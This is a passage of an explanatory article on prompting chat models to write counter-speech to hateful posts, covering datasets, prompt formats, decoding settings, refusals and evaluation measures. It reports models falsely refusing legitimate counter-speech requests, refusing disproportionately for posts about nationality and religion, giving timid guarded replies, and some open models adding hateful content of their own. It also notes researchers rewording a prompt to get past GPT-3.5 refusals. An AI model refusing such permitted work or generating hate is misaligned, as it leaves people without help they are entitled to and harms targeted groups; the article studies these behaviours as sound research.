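# Zero-shot counter-speech: prompting chat models to answer hateful online comments

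## What is counter-speech, and what does it mean to generate it zero-shot?

Counter-speech is a direct reply that challenges a hateful message. Charities and volunteers write such replies on social media as an alternative to deleting posts or suspending accounts, and since about 2019 computer scientists have tried using language models to draft them. In the most direct method, zero-shot generation, a chat model such as ChatGPT is given an instruction and the hateful post, with no example replies to imitate and no earlier training on pairs of posts and replies.

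### Hate speech and the reply to it

Hate speech has no universally accepted definition. *Machines Against Rage* (Bonaldi, 2025), a doctoral thesis on machine-written counter-speech, adopts the United Nations definition: communication that attacks or demeans a person or group because of who they are, for instance their religion, ethnicity, nationality or gender. *Not All Counterhate Tweets Elicit the Same Replies* (Albanyan, Hassan and Blanco, 2023) uses a broader definition that includes abuse of individuals, so a tweet that insults one man can count.

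One of Bonaldi's examples is mild enough to retell. A post declares that Britain has all the doctors and researchers it needs and should do without migrants. The reply points out that first- and second-generation immigrants make up most of the National Health Service, which would fail without them. It is polite, and it goes for the assumption behind the post instead of the person who wrote it. (Somebody would still need to check the staffing claim before posting it.)

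Most definitions of counter-speech require the reply to be non-aggressive, but not all researchers apply this rule. Mathew, Tharad and colleagues (2018), in *Thou shalt not hate*, counted hostile YouTube comments as a type of counter-speech. Saha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs*, reused comments from that study to train a classifier, but labelled the hostile ones as not counter-speech. Several teams call counter-speech "counter-narrative", a term social scientists also use for broader campaigns against propaganda.

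Not every counter-argument is counter-speech. Bonaldi describes a version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, whose extra training came only from arguments on the debating site Kialo. Given a call to kill Jews, it generated a reply suggesting that they could be converted to another religion instead. Although this reply opposes the post, no charity would publish it.

*Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023), a review of 90 papers, distinguishes three possible audiences for a public reply: the person who posted the hate, the people it attacks, and bystanders. The person who posted it might come to see the view as mistaken or unacceptable and stop spreading it. The people under attack see public support. Bystanders get another side of the story, which matters most to those without a firm opinion, whom campaigners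 call the "movable middle". In a simulation of Facebook discussions, Carla Schieb and Mike Preuss found that a few counter-speakers could sway a much larger audience, provided that enough of it held moderate views.

These aims can conflict. A joke that cheers the people under attack may antagonise the author, which is why charities' guidelines warn staff about sarcasm. A reply that has no effect on the author may still do some good among onlookers, though testing this requires field experiments.

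### Why people want machines to draft replies

There is far more online hate than people can answer by hand. Twitter reported that over 1.1 million accounts spread hateful content in the second half of 2020, up 77% on the previous six months. In an Ipsos survey from 2022 and 2023, two out of three respondents said they often came across hate speech online. Good replies are also slow to write. For *CONAN* (Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2019), trained staff at three non-governmental organisations (NGOs) wrote thousands of replies, which took about eight minutes each. In a pilot, the writers were too tired to be effective after three hours.

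The work also wears people down, because they have to read hateful comments before answering them. Chung and colleagues cite this in their review as a reason to automate part of the writing, since a tool that drafts replies could reduce the time staff spend with the material.

People also turn to counter-speech because it removes no speech and needs no action from the platform or the police. Deleting posts and suspending accounts exposes platforms to accusations of censorship, and it works imperfectly, since people respell banned words or move elsewhere. Many users whom Twitter had blocked went to Gab, a rival network. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 45% of Americans thought it more important that people could speak freely online, and 53% thought it more important that people felt welcome and safe.

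Generated counter-speech need not be posted automatically. Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, want generation systems to suggest replies to NGO staff, with a person making the final decision. Bonaldi takes the same position in a thesis, reasoning that models can produce false statements and repeat the stereotypes in their training data.

### From predicting words to following an instruction

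A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens it computes how likely each possible next token is, and multiplying those steps together gives the probability of a whole text:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

To generate text, the software picks a next token, adds it to the existing text, and runs the model again. In a toy example from Bonaldi, the word after "The dog" might be "chases" with a probability of 0.5, "barks" or "sleeps" with 0.2 each, and "runs" with 0.05. Always taking the likeliest word tends to produce repetitive prose. A common remedy is to draw at random from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, that group is "chases", "barks" and "sleeps". Because the draw is random, the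 same prompt can produce a different reply each time.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict text from the pages behind 45 million links shared on Reddit. A model trained this way continues the document it is given. If that document is a hateful post, the continuation could plausibly be a rebuttal or more hate.

Instruction tuning changes that by training the model further on a large mixture of tasks, each written as a request with a suitable answer, until it reliably attempts the requested task. Google's Flan-T5 was trained this way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds people's preferences. Usually, people compare several outputs for the same request, a second model learns to predict which output they would prefer, and further training shifts the language model towards outputs with high predicted scores. OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT. Developers normally ask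 for harmless answers as well as useful ones, which is one source of the guardrails that can make a chat model refuse to deal with a hateful post.

There are three usual ways to get counter-speech out of a model:

- **Fine-tuning** changes the model itself. Researchers train it on hundreds or thousands of pairs of hateful posts and replies, adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Afterwards it needs only a post as input.
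- **Few-shot** prompting leaves the weights alone. The prompt holds an instruction, a handful of example pairs and the new post, and the model continues the pattern.
- **Zero-shot** prompting drops the examples. The prompt might ask for a polite reply that challenges the post about migrants and the health service, and then give the post.

Fine-tuning was the standard method until models grew large enough for prompting to compete with it. It requires data that are expensive to collect, and Bonaldi found that fine-tuned models tended towards vague replies that would fit almost any post. Zero-shot prompting needs only a sentence or two of instruction, but without examples, all guidance on tone, length and content has to come from that instruction or from the model's general training.

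Researchers use "zero-shot" a little loosely. Saha and colleagues, who describe their study as the first to test zero-shot counter-speech, gave ChatGPT a system prompt describing it as an assistant that generates counter-speech, but gave the older models they tested only the post. The term also covers only the experimenter's procedure, so it doesn't rule out counter-speech in the training data. The main collections of counter-speech have been free to download for years, and later chat models may well have been trained on some of those replies.

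### The usual kinds of reply

Most lists of the kinds of counter-speech go back to eight strategies that Susan Benesch and colleagues identified on Twitter in 2016, including warnings of consequences and the use of images or video. Later teams added and dropped categories, and Saha and colleagues kept the six that all of them found distinct. The examples below are adapted from Chung and colleagues' review and all answer the same complaint, that immigrants are invading Britain and stealing its resources. The last column gives each kind's share of the labels on the English replies in CONAN, the collection that the NGO staff wrote.

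| Kind | Example reply | Share in CONAN |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | "Research shows that migrants pay in more than they take out." | 38% |
| Denouncing | "That is racist, and nobody should talk like this." | 19% |
| Pointing out hypocrisy | "Rich, coming from a country that helped itself to its colonies." | 16% |
| Questions | "Is it all immigrants you mind, or just the ones from poorer countries?" | 12% |
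| Humour | "Do tell the Spanish that on your next trip to the Costa del Sol." | 8% |
| Affiliation | "I'm British too and I know it's hard, but immigrants didn't take your job." | 1% |

Affiliation means building a bond with the commenter or with the people under attack, here by speaking as a fellow Briton. The trained writers in CONAN rarely did this.

The categories overlap. Annotators put two labels on more than half of the CONAN replies, although 71% of the counter-speech comments that Mathew and colleagues collected from YouTube fitted exactly one category. People also disagree about which label applies. In *A Strategy Labelled Dataset of Counterspeech*, Poudhar, Konstas and Abercrombie (2024) first asked ten colleagues to sort replies into categories and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they rewrote the guidelines and trained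 two of the annotators, agreement rose to 0.56. It was highest for questions (0.72) and lowest for denouncing (0.52). So when researchers measure how often a model produces the kind of reply it was asked for, some of the error comes from the labels.

### Who wrote the posts and the replies

Many studies use the same few datasets, usually as the source of the hateful posts and of the "human" replies that researchers compare with a model's output. The datasets differ considerably in how human those replies are.

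**CONAN** has the clearest origin. Trainers at NGOs in Britain, France and Italy wrote typical anti-Muslim posts, and more than 100 of the organisations' staff wrote replies and some further posts, for a total of 4,078 pairs in three languages. The exchanges are all simulated because publishing real interventions could have exposed the staff to reprisals. CONAN remains a common benchmark. For example, *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content* (2025) draws 3,847 of its 4,214 pairs from it. The English part contains less original material than these figures suggest. It began as 1,288 pairs built on 136 posts, and annotators then reworded each post twice, which tripled the total to the 3,864 pairs that Saha and colleagues list.

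**MultiCONAN**, which some papers call CONAN-MT, widens the range of targets to include Jews, migrants, women, LGBT+ people and other groups. Twenty NGO experts wrote 880 pairs of hateful posts and replies. Fanton and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on them, had it generate new pairs, and asked three trained student interns to approve, edit or discard the results. They then retrained the model on the pairs the interns kept and repeated the process until the dataset had 5,003 pairs, about 82% of which started as GPT-2 output. In the first round the interns discarded over 60% of the pairs they read and approved only 1.5% unchanged; three rounds later they still discarded 39%. The drafts they left unchanged were mostly short and formulaic. When a chat model does better than these reference replies, it is mostly being compared with edited text from a 2019 model, which is easier to beat than an expert's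 writing.

**DialoCONAN** extends the method to longer exchanges. Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering*, asked two NGO staff with over ten years' experience to invent 222 dialogues between a hateful user and an NGO worker like themselves. The team made the rest of its 3,059 dialogues by joining MultiCONAN pairs, paraphrasing existing turns or generating new ones with language models. Trained students again edited the results. None of the dialogues records a real exchange between two people. In the joined dialogues, the hateful user's second message existed before the reply it seems to answer, and an editor adjusted it to fit.

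The **Reddit and Gab sets** start from real conversations. Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, collected 5,020 from Reddit and 11,825 from Gab. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to mark the hateful comments and write a reply of at most 140 characters. No one posted the replies. The workers were told to avoid generic answers, but they often named the offensive word and asked the user to stop, or labelled the comment racist or sexist. Most such replies would come under denouncing in the table above.

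**ContextCounter** is the only one of these collections that consists of replies people really sent. The name comes from *Hatred Stems from Ignorance!* (Alyahya and Aldayel, 2024), whose description matches the corpus of Albanyan and colleagues. That corpus has 2,621 sets of three tweets: a hateful tweet, another user's objection, and a response to the objection. The writers were ordinary users with no training or guidelines, so some of the objections are rude. It is also the only one of these collections that includes responses to the counter-speech.

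## How is a chat model prompted to answer a hateful post, and when does it refuse?

The prompt used to show a chat model a hateful post usually has two parts. The system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user message, and the user message contains the post, sometimes with a further request. Software joins the two into a single string of tokens, from which the model generates its reply. Researchers make choices at each of these steps, and those choices differ considerably even among studies that call their method zero-shot.

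### From post to prompt

Alyahya and Aldayel used the system prompt to tell GPT-3.5 Turbo that a message would follow between XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets that mark where a text begins and ends, and to give it the instruction: "Provide a counter-narrative to the arguments of each message." For the post declaring that Britain has enough doctors and researchers to do without migrants, the user message would be just the post with a tag on either side. They sent both parts to OpenAI, each labelled with its role, and OpenAI's software arranged them in the layout the company had used in training.

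Their second model was LLaMA-2 13B Chat, which Meta lets people download, so they had to write out the prompt layout themselves. In LLaMA-2's chat format, one marker opens the user's turn, a pair of markers encloses the system prompt, the post follows, and a final marker closes the turn. Llama 3 has a different format, in which every message starts with a header naming its role and ends with a marker.

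In training, the model learned to treat the text after the closing marker as an answer to the text before it. If the markers are missing or belong to another model, it may continue the post instead of answering it, as an untuned model would.

### How the settings pick each word

The decoding settings determine how the software picks each token from the probabilities that the model computes. Suppose the reply so far runs "Without migrants, the health service would", and suppose only four words could come next (the numbers are invented). Temperature, written $T$, reshapes their probabilities:

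$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

| Next word | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| struggle | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| collapse | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| shrink | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| sing | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour likely words, and higher values make unlikely words more probable. Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*, set it to 0.7, while Saha and colleagues chose 1.2, which makes "sing" three times as likely in the example. With a 7% chance of an odd word at every step, at least one would be almost certain within 50 tokens, so researchers usually add a cut-off.

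**Top-k** keeps a fixed number of candidates. With k = 2, only "struggle" and "collapse" remain, and at a temperature of 1 their probabilities rise to 0.625 and 0.375 so that they add up to 1. Song and colleagues kept the top 8 tokens. Saha and colleagues kept the top 100 for their older models, which excludes very little.

**Top-p** is the threshold method from the earlier "dog" example. At 0.9 it keeps three of the four words here, because the first two add up to only 0.8. The number of candidates changes from step to step. If "struggle" had a probability of 0.95, top-p would keep only that word, whereas a top-k of 100 would still admit 99 others. Saha and colleagues set top-p to 0.92. The settings also interact. At a temperature of 2, "sing" would have a probability of 0.12, and a top-p of 0.92 would keep it.

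A **repetition penalty** lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, where scores are the raw numbers that the software converts into probabilities. In the usual implementation, the software divides a positive score by the penalty. If "migrants" has a score of 2 and "people" a score of 1, "migrants" is about 2.7 times as likely. If "migrants" has already appeared, a penalty of 3.5 cuts its score to 0.57, making it about two-thirds as likely as "people". Saha and colleagues used 3.5. That is a strong setting, because the penalty also applies to words like "the" and, for models such as GPT-2, the usual software counts the words of the prompt too. A reply to the post about doctors would therefore be less likely to use the word "doctors".

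Length limits are a cruder control. Saha and colleagues required replies of 40 to 60 tokens (roughly 30 to 45 English words), which rules out one-line retorts, while Song and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens. The software enforces a maximum by cutting the reply off at that point, even mid-sentence, rather than by making the model plan a shorter one. Asking for brevity in the prompt avoids the cutoff, though the model's reply may still be long.

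People rarely pay much attention to these settings when comparing studies, but they should, because the settings may contribute as much as the model to a rambling or truncated reply.

### The same instructions, or not quite

Alyahya and Aldayel's appendix shows different prompts for their two models, although they describe the instructions as the same. They told GPT-3.5 to give a "counter-narrative" to the arguments in a message enclosed in tags. For LLaMA-2, the system prompt was "provide a Counterargument to the input text below", followed by the post without tags.

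The change of noun could affect the replies, but it can't by itself explain the gap between the two models. "Counter-narrative" comes from work against hate and extremism, while "counterargument" comes from debating. A model could answer a request for a counterargument with any objection to the post, as the GPT-2 model trained on debates did. That should have led LLaMA-2, which was asked for a counterargument, to argue more than GPT-3.5, but its replies appealed to reason less often.

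The tags could also matter because they separate the post from the instructions, which helps when a post is phrased as a question or a command. Without them, a chat model may treat the post as the user's own opinion and advise the user. Asking for a counter-narrative "to the arguments" also presupposes that the post contains arguments, and some abusive tweets contain none.

Neither prompt mentions hate or specifies a tone, length, audience or speaker, so the models had to supply these from their general training. The study compares two combinations of model, wording and format. Separating the effect of the model from that of the prompt would require running both wordings on both models.

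Other teams wrote shorter or longer prompts. Saha and colleagues gave ChatGPT a one-line prompt. Saha, Datta and colleagues (2024) added a definition of counter-speech in *CROWDCOUNTER*, which introduced 3,435 crowd-written pairs of posts and replies. They fine-tuned their models with this prompt, so their results are not zero-shot, but *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) reuses the definition in both zero-shot and few-shot prompts.

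| Study and model | System prompt | User message |
|---|---|---|
| Alyahya and Aldayel, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Request for a "counter-narrative" to the arguments of a tagged message | The post, between tags |
| Alyahya and Aldayel, LLaMA-2 13B Chat | Request for a "Counterargument" to the text below | The post |
| Saha and colleagues, ChatGPT | "you are a helpful assistant that generates counterspeech" | The post |
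| Saha, Datta and colleagues, LLaMA-2 7B Chat | A role, plus a definition of counter-speech as "a strategic response to hate speech" | The post |
| Song and colleagues, LLaMA-2 7B Chat | "Generate a response in Reddit Style." | The post, introduced as a Reddit comment, and a request for counter-speech |

The definition in *CROWDCOUNTER* gives the reply two possible aims, to foster understanding or to discourage harmful behaviour. This might well make a model more conciliatory, since the definition omits correcting false claims and supporting the people under attack. The LLaMA-2 version also mistakenly describes an agent that generates "a specific type of counterspeech" without naming the type, apparently because it was adapted from the prompt that names one.

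A small addition to the prompt can make replies much longer. In *Think Like a Person Before Responding*, Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models a plain request, then asked them to write as an NGO worker, then as a compassionate NGO worker. On posts from MultiCONAN, the average reply from Llama 3.1 70B grew from 52 words to 106 and then 122. The dataset's own replies average 25 words. Even with the plain request, GPT-4o mini produced replies of 72 words, which the length limits in some of the earlier studies would have cut off.

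### What models do without an instruction

Piot and Parapar (2025), in *Decoding Hate*, gave seven models more than 26,000 hateful sentences in English with no instruction, to see how the models would react. About 4,400 came from CONAN and its successors. The other 22,000 came from the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset (DGHS), which has more slurs and open insults. They tested one of the models, Mistral, twice, the second time with its developer's safety prompt.

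A classifier first marked each output as hateful or not. Piot and Parapar then drew 100 posts from each source, and annotators sorted the outputs into six categories, with an average kappa of 0.84. The three most relevant categories are below. The other outputs continued the conversation neutrally, changed the subject or gave information.

| Model | Counter-speech (CONAN / DGHS) | Hate speech (CONAN / DGHS) | Refusal (CONAN / DGHS) |
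|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 96% / 67% | 0% / 7% | 2% / 13% |
| GPT-4 | 71% / 86% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 4% |
| Gemini Pro | 10% / 66% | 1% / 1% | 81% / 28% |
| Vicuna 7B | 84% / 16% | 4% / 58% | 3% / 2% |
| LLaMA-2 13B Chat | 1% / 27% | 80% / 56% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% / 15% | 55% / 61% | 0% / 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 14% / 4% | 69% / 68% | 1% / 1% |
| Mistral 7B with safety prompt | 24% / 16% | 32% / 41% | 34% / 17% |

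The two OpenAI models mostly objected to the post without being asked to. Gemini Pro usually declined to respond to the CONAN posts, and the LLaMA models and Mistral often added hateful content of their own.

These percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because Piot and Parapar drew the 100 posts only from those where the classifier had flagged at least one model's output. Across all posts, the classifier flagged 68% of LLaMA-2's outputs for CONAN and 35% for DGHS.

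Still, the LLaMA-2 results are odd for a model that Meta had tuned for safety. Some of the outputs that Piot and Parapar print look like the next lines of a forum thread, including one that consists of a news link and an excerpt. One would expect such outputs if the models received the posts as plain text, outside the chat format. If so, the experiment measured how these models continue a hateful document more than how they answer a hateful user. The same problem may have affected Llama 3 and Mistral, while the services that run the OpenAI and Google models add the format automatically.

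Adding a guideline to respond with counter-speech made a large difference in Piot and Parapar's study. With it, annotators judged 100% of LLaMA-2's replies to the CONAN sample and 95% of its replies to the DGHS sample to be counter-speech. For Mistral, the figures were 93% and 100%. The classifier still flagged between 5% and 19% of these replies as hateful, although the annotators found hate in only one of the four sets, in 4% of its replies. Most of the flags must therefore be false alarms, perhaps because a rebuttal often repeats the words it objects to.

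Piot and Parapar had 100 CONAN posts rewritten in polite language that kept their hateful meaning. Without any instruction, 26% of LLaMA-2's responses to these posts were hateful, compared with 1% with the counter-speech guideline.

### When the model declines

A refusal is an output that declines the task, typically with an apology. Researchers call it a false refusal when the request was legitimate, as a request for counter-speech is. A counter-speech prompt has to contain the hateful post, and safety training can make a model react to that text regardless of what the user wants done with it.

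GPT-3.5 tended to refuse when Alyahya and Aldayel asked it directly to counter an offensive post. They got around this by explaining the task in the prompt and stating that the model had to produce a counter-argument. They don't report how many refusals they got before or after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. As a rough guide to the scale, Piot and Parapar found that a later version of GPT-3.5 refused 2% of the CONAN sample and 13% of the more explicit posts when the prompt stated no purpose.

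Song and colleagues seem to have lost far more replies. They started with 29,181 pairs of posts and human replies from Reddit, and plain prompting of LLaMA-2 7B Chat left them with 14,799 generated replies, a loss of 49% taken at face value. They explain that models sometimes refuse and return nothing usable, and that they excluded those cases.

The true refusal rate was probably lower. Nearly half of the pairs came from the Reddit set of Qian and colleagues, in which several replies share one post. Saha and colleagues count only 5,257 posts among its 14,223 pairs. If Song and colleagues generated one reply per post, they started with at most about 20,200 posts and lost around 27%. Consistent with this, when they asked for ten candidates per post and kept the best, they ended up with 19,436 replies, close to 20,200. Because decoding is random, a model that refuses once may comply on the next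 attempt.

Whichever figure is right, the missing replies matter for the comparison with human writers. The model probably refused to answer the most abusive posts more often, and if so, its remaining replies answer a milder set of posts.

By 2025, refusals had almost disappeared from this task, at least in the models that Ngueajio and colleagues tested. They searched for common refusal phrases in the replies to 5,003 posts from MultiCONAN and 2,000 tweets attacking women or immigrants. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B produced none. Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, refused 18 of the 2,000 tweets (0.9%) under the plain prompt and almost none when it wrote as an NGO worker. Misogynist slurs triggered most of the refusals. They also sometimes led the model to answer as though it were the woman under attack, an error that a search for refusal phrases would miss.

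Models still sometimes refuse a related task. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to detoxify hateful posts by rewording them politely while keeping the meaning. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the dataset. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, refused 32.5% of the posts in one dataset but only 3.7% in another. GPT-3.5 refused 19.4% in the dataset that caused the most refusals.

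These refusal rates may not apply to counter-speech, for two reasons. Rewording a hateful post politely preserves its message, and a model might reasonably be more reluctant to do that than to oppose the message. Im and colleagues also counted an output as a refusal if the model did the task but added moral advice, whereas a counter-speech reply may consist entirely of moral advice.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) defines refusal differently. In its experiment, models edited people's posts on contested topics, and an LLM judge decided whether each output could itself be a social media post. If it could, it did not count as a refusal, however much it moralised. By that test, Google's Gemma 3 12B refused in 1.03% of cases in one dataset. This seems the better rule for counter-speech, because it separates a reply that someone could post from a message explaining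 to the user why there is no reply.

Im and colleagues also compared refusals across kinds of target, dividing each kind's share of the refused posts by its share of all posts. A value above 1 means that models refused such posts disproportionately often. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex. If 10% of the posts concerned nationality, for example, about 16% of the refused posts would. A counter-speech tool with the same bias would leave migrants and Muslims with fewer replies than other groups, even if its overall refusal rate looked acceptable.

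The newest models in these counts date from 2025, so a team planning to use one of the stronger models of late 2026 would do best to run its own posts through it and count the refusals.

### Do guardrails weaken the argument?

A model can accept the task and still produce a timid reply. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) tested whether guardrails cause this by comparing Mistral 7B Instruct with and without them. They also tested whether replies improve when the prompt names a particular part of the post to attack.

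The posts came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Bonaldi and colleagues took the 350 longest posts in an existing dataset, because short posts seldom contain an argument. They kept 200 that had at least one premise and a conclusion, and added 27 posts that they had partly modified. For each post, annotators checked the premises and conclusion that a model had extracted, then marked which parts were hateful and which part was easiest to rebut. They also checked a short statement of the stereotype the post implied, such as "Immigrants are inferior to whites".

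All four versions of the prompt asked for counter-speech in no more than two sentences. One didn't specify which part of the message to address, so the model answered the whole message. The other three told it to focus on the implied stereotype, the hateful part or the weakest part. All four were zero-shot; in a preliminary trial, adding examples to the prompt had made almost no difference.

Seventeen graduate-level volunteers then rated 235 replies on scales from 1 to 5. The main scale, cogency, measured how many supporting arguments a reply gave and whether they were logically sound. Replies generated without guardrails averaged 3.38 for cogency, compared with 3.04 for replies generated with them (p = 0.017). The two sets of replies scored almost the same on suitable style, which covered politeness and the absence of hate, and on an automatic safety check.

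Two replies to a post claiming that no amount of aid could civilise Black people show the difference guardrails can make. With guardrails, the model's reply described the statement as harmful and unethical, warned of the dangers of such thinking and ended with a call for a more just society. Without them, the reply was that the claim had no scientific support and that civilisation depends on culture and cooperation. The first reply mainly condemns the post, while the second at least disputes it. The contrast is not always so sharp. Stock phrases such as "let's embrace" and "it is important to" were only somewhat more common with guardrails, with 59% of them appearing in those replies.

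The choice of target interacted with the guardrails. These are the average cogency ratings:

| Part of the post to attack | With guardrails | Without guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Whole message | 2.78 | 3.53 |
| Implied stereotype | 3.27 | 3.48 |
| Hateful part | 3.06 | 3.29 |
| Weakest part | 3.03 | 3.22 |

Bonaldi and colleagues conclude that attacking the stereotype or the hateful part is better than attacking the whole message. The cogency scores support this only with guardrails on, when naming the stereotype raised the average by half a point. Without guardrails, the open prompt scored slightly higher than any of the targeted ones. Across both conditions, the stereotype prompt averaged 3.38 for cogency and the open prompt 3.18, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clearest benefit of targeting was in relevance, where attacking the hateful part scored 3.98 and attacking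 the whole message scored 3.50 (p = 0.027).

The guardrail effect also depends heavily on the open prompt, where it was about three-quarters of a point, compared with about a fifth of a point for each of the other three prompts. With 235 replies spread over eight combinations, each average rests on around 30 replies, so a few unusually good or bad ones could shift it noticeably. The main result is suggestive, and cogency was the outcome the study set out to examine, but the finding needs repeating on more models. The guardrails here were written safety instructions, whereas companies now build much of a model's caution in through training, which may affect arguments differently.

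Bonaldi and colleagues don't recommend removing guardrails, and their results suggest a milder remedy, which is to tell the guarded model which stereotype to attack. With that instruction, it came close to the unguarded model's average. But somebody has to state the stereotype first, and doing so took a lot of work for a two-sentence reply. In this study, a specially trained model proposed the stereotype and two annotators corrected it.

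## How can the quality of a reply be measured?

Bonaldi and colleagues had volunteers read every reply, which limited their guardrail study to 235 replies. Reading thousands would cost a lot and expose the readers to the same material that wears down NGO staff. Researchers have therefore looked for software to score replies. Early methods counted shared words, and since about 2023 many teams have used a language model as a judge. Neither approach measures whether a reply changes anyone's behaviour.

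### Comparing a reply with a reference

The oldest measures come from machine translation and text summarisation. They compare the generated reply with a reference, usually a reply that a person wrote to the same post.

- **BLEU** finds the share of the generated reply's words that also appear in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean. It lowers the score if the reply is shorter than the reference.
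- **ROUGE** works from the reference. ROUGE-1 is the share of its words that the generated reply contains. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.
- **METEOR** also accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word.

Take the post declaring that Britain can do without migrant doctors, and suppose that the reference reply is "Without migrants, the health service would collapse." Here are the scores of two invented replies:

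| Reply | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Patients care whether a doctor is good, not where she was born." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Without migrants, the health service would improve." | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The first reply makes a good point, but a different one from the reference, and the two have no words in common. The second agrees with the hateful post, yet it contains six of the reference's seven words. Its BLEU score is

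$$\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\cdot\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{4}{5}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.81$$

The same thing happens with real output, if less starkly. *CSEval* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares two GPT-3.5 replies to a complaint about headscarves in the neighbourhood. One treats a headscarf as a choice of clothing like any other and scores 0.34 on ROUGE-1. The other challenges the stereotype behind the complaint and explains what the hijab means to the women who wear it. Hengle and colleagues consider it the better reply, but it scores only 0.08.

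**BERTScore** and **BLEURT** compare the meanings of two texts instead of their exact words. For BERTScore, a language model turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and each token is then matched with the most similar one in the other text. BLEURT is a model trained to predict how people would rate the similarity of two texts. BLEURT scores have no fixed range and are often negative. Both measures can give credit for "physician" where the reference has "doctor", but a reply still scores lower if it makes a different point from the reference. The two headscarf replies have BERTScores of 0.88 and 0.85, the same order as with ROUGE but with a smaller gap.

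Having several reference replies helps, because a good reply is then more likely to resemble one of them. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2024) report in *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation* that CONAN has almost 13 replies per hateful post, but MultiCONAN has only 1.35. They also point out that none of these measures takes the hateful post into account.

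To check a measure, researchers correlate its scores with human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one falls as the other rises. Jones, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore this way on 180 pairs of posts and replies in *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models*, and all the correlations fell between −0.10 and 0.01. Lorenzo Cima and colleagues later found negative correlations too. The correlations in CSEval are higher, at least for how well a reply argues, where ROUGE-L and BERTScore both correlate with expert ratings at about 0.35.

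### Classifiers and reading ease

A classifier can score a reply without a reference reply to compare it with. Saha and colleagues used several classifiers, each of which outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained the one for counter-speech on 4,175 examples of counter-speech and 9,765 other comments. Its F1 score was 0.70, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are counter-speech with the share of counter-speech that gets flagged.

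This classifier reads only the reply, so it can't measure whether the reply fits the post. It may also be partly detecting careful prose, which would favour chat models, because all the comments in its training data that weren't counter-speech came from YouTube, while some of the counter-speech came from the NGO staff behind CONAN.

Their counter-argument classifier does take both texts as input. They trained it on pairs of arguments, half from the same side of a topic and half from opposite sides. It reached an F1 of 0.62, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Two arguments from opposite sides also don't necessarily respond to each other, so even a perfect classifier would detect disagreement more than rebuttal.

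Toxicity classifiers are meant to flag replies that would inflame the exchange, but they are prone to false positives, as in Piot and Parapar's study. In CSEval, a toxicity classifier's scores correlate only weakly (0.22) with expert ratings of aggressiveness.

Saha and colleagues also report the Flesch reading ease score, which normally runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for easier text:

$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

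"Without migrants, the health service would collapse" has 7 words and 11 syllables, which gives it a Flesch reading-ease score of 67. Replacing "collapse" with "improve" reverses the claim but leaves the score unchanged. The formula is useful only for spotting replies that are too dense for social media.

The choice of measure can decide which model comes first. Saha and colleagues compared fine-tuned models in *CROWDCOUNTER*, and none was best on every measure. Llama was best for relevance and Flan-T5 for quality of language, while Llama and DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, had the highest counter-speech scores.

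### Ratings by people

Researchers check automatic measures against human ratings, usually on scales. For CSEval, Hengle and colleagues recruited five people who had published papers or written theses on hate speech or counter-speech. These experts rated 7,926 model-generated replies on four qualities:

- **Relevance** (1 to 5): whether the reply deals with the central theme of the post.
- **Coherence** (1 to 5): whether it gives specific, logical and evidence-based arguments against the prejudice in the post.
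- **Aggressiveness** (1 to 5, lower is better): how confrontational it is, including insults and personal attacks.
- **Suitability** (1 to 3): whether someone could post it without editing.

The experts' average ratings for four replies show that a reply can score higher on one of these qualities than on another. All four replies respond to a post claiming that Black people are in the country illegally and cannot work.

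| Reply, in summary | Relevance | Coherence | Aggressiveness | Suitability |
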